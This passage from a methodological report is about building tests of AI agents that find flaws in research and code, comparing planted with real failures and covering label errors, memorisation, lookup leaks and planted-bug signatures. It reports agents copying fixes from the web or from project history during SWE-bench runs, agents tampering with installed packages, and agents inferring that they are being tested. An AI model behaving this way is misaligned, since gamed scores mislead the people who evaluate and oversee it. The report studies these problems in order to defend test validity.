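Bad labels were most common among the hardest items. Validators accepted 66% of the pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all got wrong, and 93% of the pairs that at least two of the models got right. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "mistakes" will therefore be items with doubtful labels. Removing easy items, as *Tampered ML* does, also raises the share of items with doubtful labels.

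Automatic filters may not solve this. Dong planted bugs in short programs and meant to keep only those that broke something the task description required. The auditing model flagged 90 of the 92 bugs that passed the filters, compared with 11 of the 92 unmodified versions. But a later review found that one filter, meant to confirm that an input exposed the bug, only checked whether a field contained any text. None of the filters established that the description determined the correct answer. The model flagged 33 of 110 naturally occurring bugs, but these came from different programming problems, so the planting may not explain the lower rate.

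### Clean twins that are not clean

Dong found that some of his clean twins were not sound. The auditing model flagged 12 of the 74 clean research packages, which looks like a false-alarm rate of 16%. On reading the flags one by one, eight turned out to be correct. Several reports stated that the program had taken its inputs from a particular file when it had not, and others gave a wrong unit. Only four flags were mistaken, or about 5%. (Models made all the ratings in these studies, so no human has confirmed the eight.)

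An earlier trial had revealed a worse defect. The reports described a run that no file in the package could have performed, and the model flagged the discrepancy. Dong added the missing script and started again.

The instructions can also cause false alarms. In another study, Dong had the model audit programs that each carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the task description began with the whole problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, partly because they did not solve all of it. After he rewrote the description around the single step, that rate fell to 36.0%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Some of the remaining flags may be correct, since the benchmark that supplied the programs contains contradictory instructions and weak tests.

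Published papers are even less reliable as clean twins. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign on a minor term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Each paper had three flawed copies, with up to four planted errors each, and one copy with none added.

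Twelve reviewing systems then read the papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own multi-agent system, had the highest detection rate in astrophysics, at 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest in machine learning, at 81.1%. The choice of model made a large difference. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

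Zubeldia and colleagues used models and, for numbers and equations, automatic calculations to classify each complaint about an unaltered paper as correct, false or ambiguous, instead of assuming that all were false. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, meaning that less than 10% of their complaints were clearly false. This rate does not measure how many sound papers a system wrongly rejected. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only three (2.8%) were classified as false. The rest, about seven per paper, were correct or ambiguous, so papers without planted errors still contained errors of their own.

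The rates are also somewhat uncertain because no human checked how these complaints were classified. Part of Skepthical judged the complaints about mathematics, which may have favoured it over the other systems.

Dong also cites a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer in which language models reviewed statistical scripts. The models found the planted flaws almost every time, but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. If only 5% of scripts were flawed, about 10% to 24% of the scripts such a model flagged would have a flaw, even if it found every flaw.

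Before publishing a false-alarm rate, a builder should have an expert read every flag on a clean item, or a random sample if there are too many. When the expert confirms a defect, the builder can repair it in both versions of the item and rerun all the systems. Repairing the item is harder than deleting it, but it keeps the cases in which a careful agent noticed something the builder had missed.

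## Checking whether the model already knows the failure

An agent that names the flaw in a test item may have already known the answer rather than recognised the flaw itself. This can happen in three ways, two of which are illustrated by the leak in the civil-war research. Critics have described the leak in print, so a model may have read about it in training. If it hasn't, an agent with web access can search for the paper's title and find the criticism during the test.

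The third route affects planted flaws. If a builder plants the same leak in a sound published paper, nobody will have written about the flaw, but a model that remembers the original may notice that a step has moved. Baumgärtner and Gurevych recommend planting as a source of uncontaminated items, and no model can have trained on a new discrepancy. But they plant their discrepancies in public code for public papers, which a model may know well, so planting a flaw in published work does not by itself prevent contamination.

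### Recalling a published fix

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found that some tests were faulty and that models had memorised some of the fixes. To test for memorisation, it gave GPT-5 each task and its original fix, then 15 turns to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash knew. A judging model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks and fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change and its line numbers.

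Some matches are better evidence than others that the model already knows the fix. One task was to stop Django, a web framework, from querying its database when the username is missing. A programmer could guess most of the fix from that description. But GPT-5.2's version also checked for a missing password, as the original fix does, although the hint had not mentioned passwords.

OpenAI published examples but no count. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a count for other models. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece and checked the model's replies for facts it had not yet been given. Every model showed some evidence of memory on more than 65% of the 500 tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The larger figure appears to include tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which may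 sometimes be a good guess. Repeating the test on tasks from after the model's training cutoff (the date of its newest training data) would show how often such guesses succeed.

A recall test can also miss knowledge, because a model may benefit from a fix that it cannot recite. Comparing the model's answers with the published fix has the same limit. *DDBench* (2026), a set of public bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 successful repairs with the original fixes. It found that 44 repairs shared no lines with the original fix, and most of the others overlapped only partly. *DDBench* takes this to mean that there is no strong evidence of memorisation, but does not claim to rule it out.

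Excluding tasks flagged by a recall test reduces the sample size. Dropping every SWE-bench Verified task with some sign of memory would leave fewer than 175 of the 500, while dropping only those where the model recalled part of the fix or tests would leave fewer than 410. Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorisation when it reported scores for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). Models remember different tasks, so excluding the tasks that any of them remembers would leave an even smaller set.

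### What models know about retractions

Thelwall tested whether three open-weight models could identify retracted papers without web access. He started with the 250 retracted or questionable articles that had received the most attention on social media, and kept 161 that had abstracts and were retracted before October 2023, at least about nine months before the models' training cutoffs. He gave the models each title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted, and why.

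| Model | Retractions recognised (of 161) | Retractions denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

For comparison, Thelwall questioned models on 34,070 articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. Given the title and abstract, the models falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06%. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims and 48,977 correct denials, an error rate of 0.11%. Nearly half of the full-text responses contained no usable answer, so the 0.11% covers only the rest.

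The models probably remembered some retractions. All three recognised the same 14 articles, when the expected number would be below one if their answers were independent. Some correct answers may still be guesses, since the retracted articles were famous and most of the comparison articles were not.

The models' denials are weaker evidence that they had not learned of the retractions. Their answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract, so the models may have checked only the text for a label, without using what they had learned. These models are also fairly small, and larger ones may recall more.

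When the models correctly reported that a paper had been retracted, their explanations of what was wrong with it were usually partly or completely wrong. If a test only requires a verdict on the paper, an agent could pass by remembering the retraction, so it should also have to identify the flaw. The test's builder also has to remove obvious labels. Three of the MDPI articles turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and when given the full text, the models recognised these retractions in eight of nine cases.

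### Finding the fix during the test

A model that hasn't memorized the answer may still be able to look it up. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a model's audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history, because the copy supplied for the test included changes made after the bug. The agent had retrieved the fix in one of these ways in 63% of the successful runs. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a competing model called Composer, but his results are even worse for Composer.

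*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the later history from SWE-bench Pro, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages.

| Study | Removed | Drop in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, SWE-bench Pro | History and most web access | Composer 2.5: 20.7; Opus 4.8: 14.1; Opus 4.6: under 1 |
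| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | Later history | Opus 4.6: 6.9; Sonnet 4.6: 3.7; GPT-5.4: 3.3 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Later history | Opus 4.7: 8.0; Kimi 2.6: 5.0; Qwen 3.6-flash: 2.0 |

Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in one study and less than one in another, on the same set of tasks. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Jain saw more lookups when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, two Qwen models told to inspect the history scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did without the later history. A measurement of leakage in one set-up therefore doesn't carry over to another.

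Copying a fix also doesn't mean that the agent needed it, so a score with lookups allowed can't show which tasks the agent could have solved on its own. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of those, or about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points without the lookups. It could presumably have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern: a frontier model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

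An agent without web access can still read the stored history with a single command, as *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out. Dan and colleagues therefore removed the history and blocked all of the agent's network access except to the model. They also grade each solution in a fresh copy of the project, because some agents that could not download a fix had tampered with stored software packages instead.

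Even then, small clues can remain. In one task that Jain describes, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with a program already installed on the test machine. The program was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

All these figures come from software. Failures in papers may be even easier to look up, since a retraction notice is usually attached to the article. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak in search results: the name of the test set, context that narrows down the answer, and the question and answer together. A builder who searches only for the full answer key could miss the first two.

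Blocking lookups also restricts legitimate research. An agent may need to find related papers or data, and it is good practice to check whether a cited paper has been retracted. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its ban on web access can hide material linked from a task. For some agents, it also counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used a command that displays the project's history, even though the agent may have had an innocent reason.

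A builder can instead supply a fixed collection of papers and documentation with no notices or criticism of the item. This keeps some of the normal research process, but the builder has to find and remove every mention of the flaw.

### Remembering the sound original

These lookup controls don't stop a model from remembering a host. Chen and colleagues studied this kind of memory by disguising the codebases in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files and functions, so a Django component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reordered definitions, rewrote some of the code without changing what it does, and reworded the task, but kept the bug and the tests the same.

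Four models' solve rates were 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised versions. Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately on three models, and renaming had the largest effect. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix, mostly because it had to search for code that it had found immediately in the original version.

Unfamiliar names could simply make code harder to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because the model lost about a quarter of its successes when SWE-bench Verified was disguised, and the same loss here would be only four or five tasks.

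*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that also suggests models remember SWE-bench. Models could recall the paths of relevant files up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, compared with up to 53% for code outside it.

These studies of real bug repair show that a model can benefit from knowing a codebase, but they don't measure how often that knowledge exposes a planted flaw. A more direct check is to give the model the host up to the altered passage and ask it to continue from memory. If it restores details that it could not have inferred, it knows the original. The builder should also run this check on papers published after the model's training cutoff, to measure how often it guesses such details.

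A builder can also disguise the flawed item and its clean twin in the same way. This preserves the sample size, but somebody has to check that the rewriting has not introduced another flaw, and a model may still recognise the experiment by its results.

A model's memory can help it, but it can also cause errors. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's check of unmatched discrepancies, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's three wrong reports came from misremembering another paper's formula.

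### Comparing older and newer papers

If memory helps, models should do worse on papers published after their training cutoffs. Baumgärtner and Gurevych split SciCoQA by publication year and found that most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025. The Gemini models had cutoffs in January 2025 and the others in 2024, so they had seen little or nothing from 2025. Baumgärtner and Gurevych regard this result as support for concerns about contamination.

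Gemini 2.5 Flash makes the result less clear because it did not do worst on the newest papers, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same cutoff, did. Newer papers may also be harder for reasons other than memory. Models find fewer discrepancies in long inputs. GPT-5 found 77.5% when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens (pieces of text of roughly a word or less), but only 50.7% when some of it came after 131,000. If newer codebases are larger, or newer papers have more undocumented steps, scores would fall even if memory had no effect. Newer methods may be less familiar to a model even if it never memorised individual papers.

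Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps separate these explanations. Suppose one model has a cutoff in mid-2024 and the other in early 2025. The second scores 5 points higher on papers from 2023, which both may have seen, and 15 points higher on papers from late 2024, which only the second may have seen. Harder papers would tend to lower both scores, so they probably don't explain the extra 10 points.

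For a real failure, both the paper and the first public description of the error should be newer than the model's training cutoff. For a planted flaw, the publication date of the work it was planted in matters. SciCoQA plants its discrepancies in versions of the code from October 2025, after the leading models' cutoffs, but many of the papers and most of their code may be years older.

A comparison that finds no difference can also mislead. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) quotes the original SWE-bench paper's claim that a task's difficulty does not correlate with when developers resolved it. That claim concerns much older models, and later recall tests found extensive memory of the same tasks.

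Splitting by date can require a large sample. Suppose a model detects half of the failures in 300 older items and 40% in 40 newer ones. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −6 to 26 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 newer items, the interval would run from about 3 to 17.

Software projects produce enough new bugs to replace those that models may have seen in training. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects tasks automatically and continuously, and its first release had more than 21,000. Retractions accumulate too slowly for this and often come years after publication.

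### Withholding the paper

Baumgärtner and Gurevych also gave eight models the code without the paper. A model then can't compare the two, so it needs another source of information about what the code should do.

| Discrepancies | Found with paper and code | Found with code only | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 39.9% | 20.8% | 48.3% |
| Planted | 52.5% | 36.3% | 30.8% |

(The relative drops are the published figures and differ slightly from those implied by the rounded averages.)

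The models still found about half as many real discrepancies as before, and more than two thirds as many planted ones. They may have remembered the papers, but the codebases also contain clues. Many include a readme with an abstract or summary of the method, and comments may describe what the code should do. A planted edit may also contradict a comment that the builder forgot to change.

The smaller drop for planted discrepancies doesn't show that models remember those papers better. Paper omissions make up 32% of the real discrepancies but only 12% of the planted ones, and a model without the paper has little chance of knowing what the paper leaves out, so the drop should be larger on the real set. Planted discrepancies were also easier to begin with, so a similar loss in percentage points is a smaller relative drop. The average drop was 19.2 points on real discrepancies and 16.3 on planted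 ones. GPT-5 showed the reverse, dropping 12.0 points on real discrepancies and 19.0 on planted ones.

A cleaner version of this check would remove readme files and comments, then compare the models' results on papers from before and after the cutoff. If the models did equally well on both, memory of the papers would be unlikely to explain their performance.

Withholding evidence keeps every test item and requires only extra runs, but it does not suit every kind of failure. When the failure is a faulty proof, the evidence is in the paper itself, so the builder can provide only the title and abstract and ask what is wrong. A correct answer suggests prior knowledge or a lucky guess. A wrong answer is weaker evidence about prior knowledge, because the model may recall the flaw only when given the full text.

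### Using private failures

Failures from unpublished work can avoid all three routes, provided the host is also unpublished. Another advantage of private code, according to Jain, is that agents can search the web as they would in normal work, because the answer isn't there.

A test set can be public even if models remember it poorly. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the fixes for SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were online, so agents could copy many of them.

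Private items can also leak. A company's models may have been trained on its internal code or discussions, and a private project often includes public code that a model recognises. Testing a model through its developer's online service sends the items to that developer, who could later train on them unless an agreement prevents it.

The main drawback of a private test set is that outsiders cannot repeat the test or catch faulty items, such as the unsolvable problems in OpenAI's private set of research bottlenecks. Private sets also tend to be small, because somebody has to write new problems or get permission to use unpublished work. A builder can publish a few sample items and let outside experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. This allows some independent checking of the labels, but other researchers still have to trust those experts.

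## Checking whether planted failures look artificial

A flaw that looks planted can give an agent an unfair advantage, even if the agent knows nothing about the host. The agent may notice that someone altered a file without understanding why the alteration is wrong. This raises its score on planted failures but doesn't help it with real ones.

The invented gene study, with its genes picked before the split, shows what to look for.

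| Signature | How it might appear in the gene study |
|---|---|
| A change confined to one place | One script has a later date than every other file in the project |
| A style unlike the surrounding text | The gene-picking step has long variable names and neat comments, and the rest of the script has neither |
| A flaw too central to overlook | The leak raises accuracy from 51% to 74%, which is the report's main claim |
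| Exactly one flaw per item | The agent reports the leak and stops reading, because every earlier item had one flaw |
| Habits of the planting model | Half of the flawed studies in the test leak data through gene selection, because the model that planted the flaws keeps choosing it |

Text-only edits often leave contradictions too.

Some of these features also occur in real failures. A real leak can be large, and developers fix many real bugs by changing a single line. A feature is a signature only if it is more common in planted failures than in real ones of the same kind, so the builder needs some real failures for comparison. Exactly one flaw per item is almost certainly unrealistic for papers, since an AI checker found more than four mistakes per paper on average. The builder can fix this by varying the number of flaws.

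### Asking programmers which bugs are real

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) made bugs by deleting the body of a function or class and having a language model rewrite it from the documentation and surrounding code. They kept a rewrite if it failed at least one of the project's tests. One rewritten function lacked the error handling for invalid input, which a human programmer might also forget.

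They then showed 11 Python programmers a mix of these bugs and real ones from GitHub issues, and asked which were which. Of their 377 answers, 55.17% were correct. Guessing would get about 50%.

The programmers tended to answer "real". They called 65% of the real bugs real, but also 55% of the planted ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 50% to 60%, and it is probably too narrow, because it assumes independent answers and each person gave about 34.

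The programmers also saw different material than an agent would see in a test. They had the fix, the error log and a short description of each bug written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Having one model describe every bug may have made the real and planted bugs look more alike. The programmers also saw only a snippet of code, so they had little chance of noticing a function whose style didn't match the rest of the project.

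*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) asked experts with more than five years of Python experience to judge whether a bug had occurred naturally or a language model had planted it. They saw only the task and the faulty program, not the fix. On 100 programs of each kind, they were right 55.0% of the time. The 95% interval, from 48.1% to 61.7%, includes both chance (50%) and accuracies above 60%, so the study doesn't show that planted bugs are indistinguishable from natural ones.

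The comparison set is a more serious problem. The "natural" bugs came from a collection called DebugBench, which the same appendix describes as synthetic. If those bugs were planted too, the experts had no real bugs to identify, and their score is no evidence that planted bugs look real. Anyone who repeats such a study should first trace every "real" item to its source, especially since Jahangirova and colleagues found that people who collect real faults often invent the missing parts.

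A builder needs about 1,070 independent judgements for a margin of error of three percentage points. Most builders will have to accept a wider margin and should report it.

### What the RXSynth classifiers had to distinguish

A classifier can judge far more items than people can, and it may detect statistical patterns they miss. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) used classifiers for a purpose other than checking whether items look artificial, though the scores it reports resemble results from such a check.

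Eslamloo and Roy began with 170 real pairs of Java methods (functions that belong to a class). Each pair consisted of a faulty method and the developer's repair. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 one or two pairs at a time and had it write new pairs with the same kind of mistake. After validation, 4,275 synthetic pairs remained. They trained seven kinds of classifier on these pairs. Each classifier received a single method and had to decide whether it was the faulty or the repaired version, but none had to decide whether it was real or synthetic.

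The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen faulty method a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen repaired one. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5. Suppose two faulty methods score 0.9 and 0.4, and two repaired ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The faulty method scores higher in three of the four pairs of faulty and repaired methods, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

| Training data | ROC-AUC on the real pairs |
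|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs, without any modelled on the test bugs | 0.55–0.61 |
| Real pairs from other bugs | About 0.64 |
| Synthetic pairs, including those modelled on the test bugs | 0.83 |

The low scores mean that the classifiers could hardly recognise a faulty method on its own, whether trained on real or synthetic bugs, so the scores are not evidence that the synthetic bugs look real.

The jump to 0.83 still shows test builders that a synthetic bug keeps traces of the real one behind it. This happened without direct copying, as even the closest match between a synthetic and a real method shared less than half of their five-token sequences. Anyone who trains a classifier to separate planted from real failures should therefore keep each real bug and everything modelled on it on the same side of the train-test split. A flawed item and its clean twin should also be kept together.

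Eslamloo and Roy also compared the real and synthetic code directly, which is better evidence about signatures. The synthetic methods were close to a reference set of 157 real ones on seven measures of size and structure, but they contained less incidental code. For example, real methods that crashed by using a missing object averaged 0.46 type conversions each, while the synthetic ones averaged 0.07. The synthetic code fitted more into each line, and when the real example was long, the synthetic method had about a fifth fewer statements.

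The constructs that cause each kind of crash appeared about as often as in real code, so the signature was mostly in the code around the bug. A person looking for the bug would probably ignore the signature, but a classifier could use it.

Showing the planting model real examples helps. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o wrote faulty methods with a median of three statements when it had no examples, compared with nine in real code. With examples and a target length, its median rose to nine.

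A builder can test for signs that give planted failures away by training a classifier to tell real failures from planted ones on some projects, then testing it on others. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 would mean that this classifier did no better than chance on the new projects, though a better one might.

Very simple rules are also worth trying. Eslamloo and Roy found that always picking the longer of two methods as the repaired one was right for 84.7% of the real pairs. Two language models they had trained for the task were right for only 70.4% and 74.8%. The rule works because developers often repair this kind of bug by adding a check. In a side-by-side test like *Tampered ML*, a consistent difference in length would let an agent choose correctly without understanding either version.

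### Looking alike and being equally hard to find

Even if judges and classifiers can't tell planted failures from real ones, the planted ones may be easier or harder to find, because detection also depends on where the flaw is, how much the agent has to read and what it knows about the subject. A planted leak in a 60-line script and a real one spread over three files might look equally natural to a judge who sees only the lines at fault, but an agent would probably find the planted one sooner.

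The results by planting model in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* illustrate the problem. The models under test repaired an average of 83.1% of the bugs planted by GPT-5.1-Codex, 75.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.6% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts could not reliably pick out bugs from this benchmark, yet these three groups cannot all be as hard as real bugs. (The experts' results are not broken down by planting model, so one group may have looked more artificial than the others.)

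Conversely, a judge may see at once that a model has rewritten a 200-line file but still not know which line is wrong.

RXSynth provides some evidence of this. Despite the differences in incidental code, models shown both versions of a method identified the faulty one about as often in synthetic pairs as in real ones.

| Model | Real pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
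| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly perfect on both, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Llama's result is more informative, although Llama tended to choose whichever version came first.

As in *Tampered ML*, comparing two versions was much easier than judging one alone. When GPT-5.5 saw each real method alone, it called 97.6% of the faulty ones faulty, but also 58.8% of the repaired ones. Scores on real and planted failures could differ more in that harder task, so similar scores on pairs are weak evidence that scores would be similar in ordinary review.

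### Flaws that stand out from everything else

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each:

- one that predicted too low a risk for a certain group of patients
- one that reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age
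- one with a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular blood pressure.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told which ones had a planted flaw. It could only request the models' predictions for patients it made up.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those 69. The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the effective sample size is 24 flaws, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

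The planted flaws were probably much larger than the models' natural irregularities. The steps and group errors were 1.0 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds of the outcome by about 2.7. When Liu and Yang checked the problems GPT-6 Astra reported, they required a step or group error to be at least 0.25. Most of the reports that failed their checks described real effects smaller than this. The only flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals.

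Listing the planted flaw first could also reflect good judgement, since an auditor should begin with the most serious problem. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no natural flaws of known size for comparison. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written to find them caught all 24. The 96% detection rate is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-6 Astra would find a subtler flaw of a kind the prompt didn't name.

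GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models, so a scorer who checked only whether it had objected to a model would have learned very little. These reports can still help a builder choose more realistic flaws. After confirming which natural irregularities are real, the builder can plant flaws of similar size alongside larger ones and report the detection rate for each size.

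Test software can reveal that a failure was planted. In an early version of this audit, a failed call returned an error message that exposed the layer of code adding the flaw. Liu and Yang fixed this before the first run. They also confirmed that flawed and clean models answered every call in the same form, and later searched the logs for attempts to inspect the hidden code. They found none in the runs with planted flaws. Any builder who adds flaws through software should run the same checks, including triggering some errors on purpose.

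### Breaking code by accident

People and models that deliberately plant flaws tend to think of the same few. Sonwane and colleagues avoided this by collecting bugs that an agent introduced by accident. They told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to invent a new feature for a software project and add it without breaking anything that already worked. They then ran the project's tests and kept the result as a bug if any test failed. If none did, the agent continued changing the code.

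They compared these accidental bugs with bugs the same agent had introduced on purpose, human-written bugs from R2E-Gym, and deliberate bugs from the SWE-smith collection, some made by fixed rules and others by models rewriting code.

| | Human-written | Deliberate, SWE-smith | Deliberate, by the agent | Accidental, by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
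| Repaired by GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Repaired by GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |

The accidental bugs were the most varied. SWE-smith contained mainly errors in logic and conditions. When the agent broke code on purpose, it mostly produced errors in tracking program state or in modifying data shared with another part of the program. The mix of accidental bugs was closer to that of human-written ones. These comparisons are approximate because a model helped sort the bugs into types.

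But the accidental bugs were not realistic in every way. Their changes were more than ten times as large as those in SWE-bench Verified, which average 394 tokens, and touched an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.2. An agent that can see the project's history might reasonably look for the bug in the big new feature first. The accidental bugs were also harder than the human-written ones for all three models. That may be useful for training, but a test meant to represent real failures should match their difficulty. For Claude Sonnet 4, the SWE-smith bugs came much closer to that difficulty.

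To make the clean twin, it would be better to repair the bug and keep the new feature than to use the project from before the feature was added. That earlier version lacks the whole feature as well as the bug.

The method could work for research too. A builder could ask an agent to add patients from a second hospital to the gene study without changing the analysis. While merging the two datasets, the agent might move the gene selection ahead of the split. Software tests would seldom reveal such a mistake, so an expert would have to read each altered study, and many of the additions would be sound. The mistakes would also still reflect the habits of the model that made them.

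### Harmless edits and other controls

A harmless edit can show whether an agent is reacting to the flaw or just to signs of editing. The builder prepares three versions of each study: the original, one with the planted flaw, and one with a harmless change of similar length in the same place. The same model should make both edits.

Suppose an agent reports a problem in 10 of 100 original studies, 30 of the harmlessly edited ones and 70 of the flawed ones. Comparing the flawed studies with the originals would attribute 60 extra reports to the flaws. But the harmless edits alone led to 20 extra reports, so the fairer figure is 40. The builder should also read those 20 reports, because they may directly reveal the signature.

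The edit must not introduce a mistake in the method or change the result. In the gene study, the builder could rewrite the code that picks the genes but keep it after the split. Filling in missing values before the split would not be suitable, because that is still a mistake and the agent would be right to report it. The builder should rerun the edited code with the same seeds, confirm that the results are identical, and have an expert read the edit.

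One experiment in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested whether planted bugs stand out when their style differs from that of the surrounding code. Models first rewrote correct programs without changing what they did, and then either the same model or a different one planted the bugs. When a different model had planted them, the models under test repaired almost the same share of bugs (86.8% compared with 86.6%), and their final programs passed the tests slightly less often. Bugs that stood out should have been easier to repair, so style made little difference here. However, the models already knew that each program had a bug, and style could matter more when nobody has told the agent to look for one.

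Using different models to plant flaws and to be tested prevents a model from benefiting from its own habits, as GPT-5 may have done on the flaws it wrote for FLAWS. Using several planting models is even better, provided the builder reports the scores for each. Scores on bugs planted by GPT-5.1-Codex and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by more than 15 points, which shows how much a score can depend on the planting model.

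Blind human judges are still useful alongside these controls. They should see exactly what the agent will see, with real and planted failures mixed together, and give a reason for every answer. Even if their accuracy is close to 50%, a reason that keeps coming up is worth investigating.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may infer from the overall set-up that it is being tested, even if the flaw looks natural. It might then search for mistakes that it would never check for in ordinary work. Jain's example of the 2019 bug that failed to appear shows that agents can draw conclusions from small clues. In a research test, an unusually tidy project or a report from a nonexistent hospital might prompt a similar inference.

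Harmless edits can't reveal this problem, because the agent would be equally suspicious of all three versions. A builder could instead put the same flawed study in a bare test folder and in a realistic project with emails, old drafts and an ordinary request. If the agent detects the flaw much less often in the realistic project, the test folder may have prompted it to look for flaws. The extra files could also distract the agent, so both settings need similar amounts of reading and a version of the study without the flaw.

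The agent's notes may contain remarks about being tested, but these are hard to interpret. An agent can suspect a test without writing it down. It can also find an obvious flaw first and conclude from it that the study is a test, so the suspicion did not help it find the flaw. The builder should record whether such a remark came before or after the agent found the flaw.

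## Measuring whether planted failures predict performance on real ones

A planted failure can look natural and still be easier to find than a real one, so anyone relying on planted failures has to compare agents' scores on the two kinds. The scores may rank agents in the same order, so that the agent that finds the most planted failures also finds the most real ones. They may also agree in level, so that an agent that finds 70% of planted failures also finds about 70% of real ones.

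Suppose three agents find 80%, 60% and 40% of the planted failures in a test, and 40%, 30% and 20% of the real ones. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and rank the agents in the same order, so someone choosing between the agents could safely use the planted scores. But each agent finds real failures at only half the rate it finds planted ones, so anyone who used the planted scores to decide whether the best agent can work unsupervised would badly overestimate it.

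### Mutants and real software faults

Software testers have been asking this question for decades. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches. The score is useful only if suites that catch more mutants also catch more real faults.

In 2014, Just and colleagues tested whether mutants, which are small planted faults, can substitute for real ones, using 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more of the real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code each suite ran. Common kinds of mutant were a reasonable substitute for 73% of the real faults, because tests able to expose those faults also caught additional mutants. No mutants were a reasonable substitute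 for another 17%.

Papadakis and colleagues objected in 2018 that much of this correlation comes from the size of the test suites. A suite with more tests catches more mutants and more real faults, so the two scores rise together even if they are otherwise barely related. Among suites of the same size, they found only weak correlations. Still, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

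The same objection applies to tests of AI systems, but the confounder is general ability instead of suite size, because a more capable model will probably find more failures of every kind.

### The order of 22 models in SciCoQA

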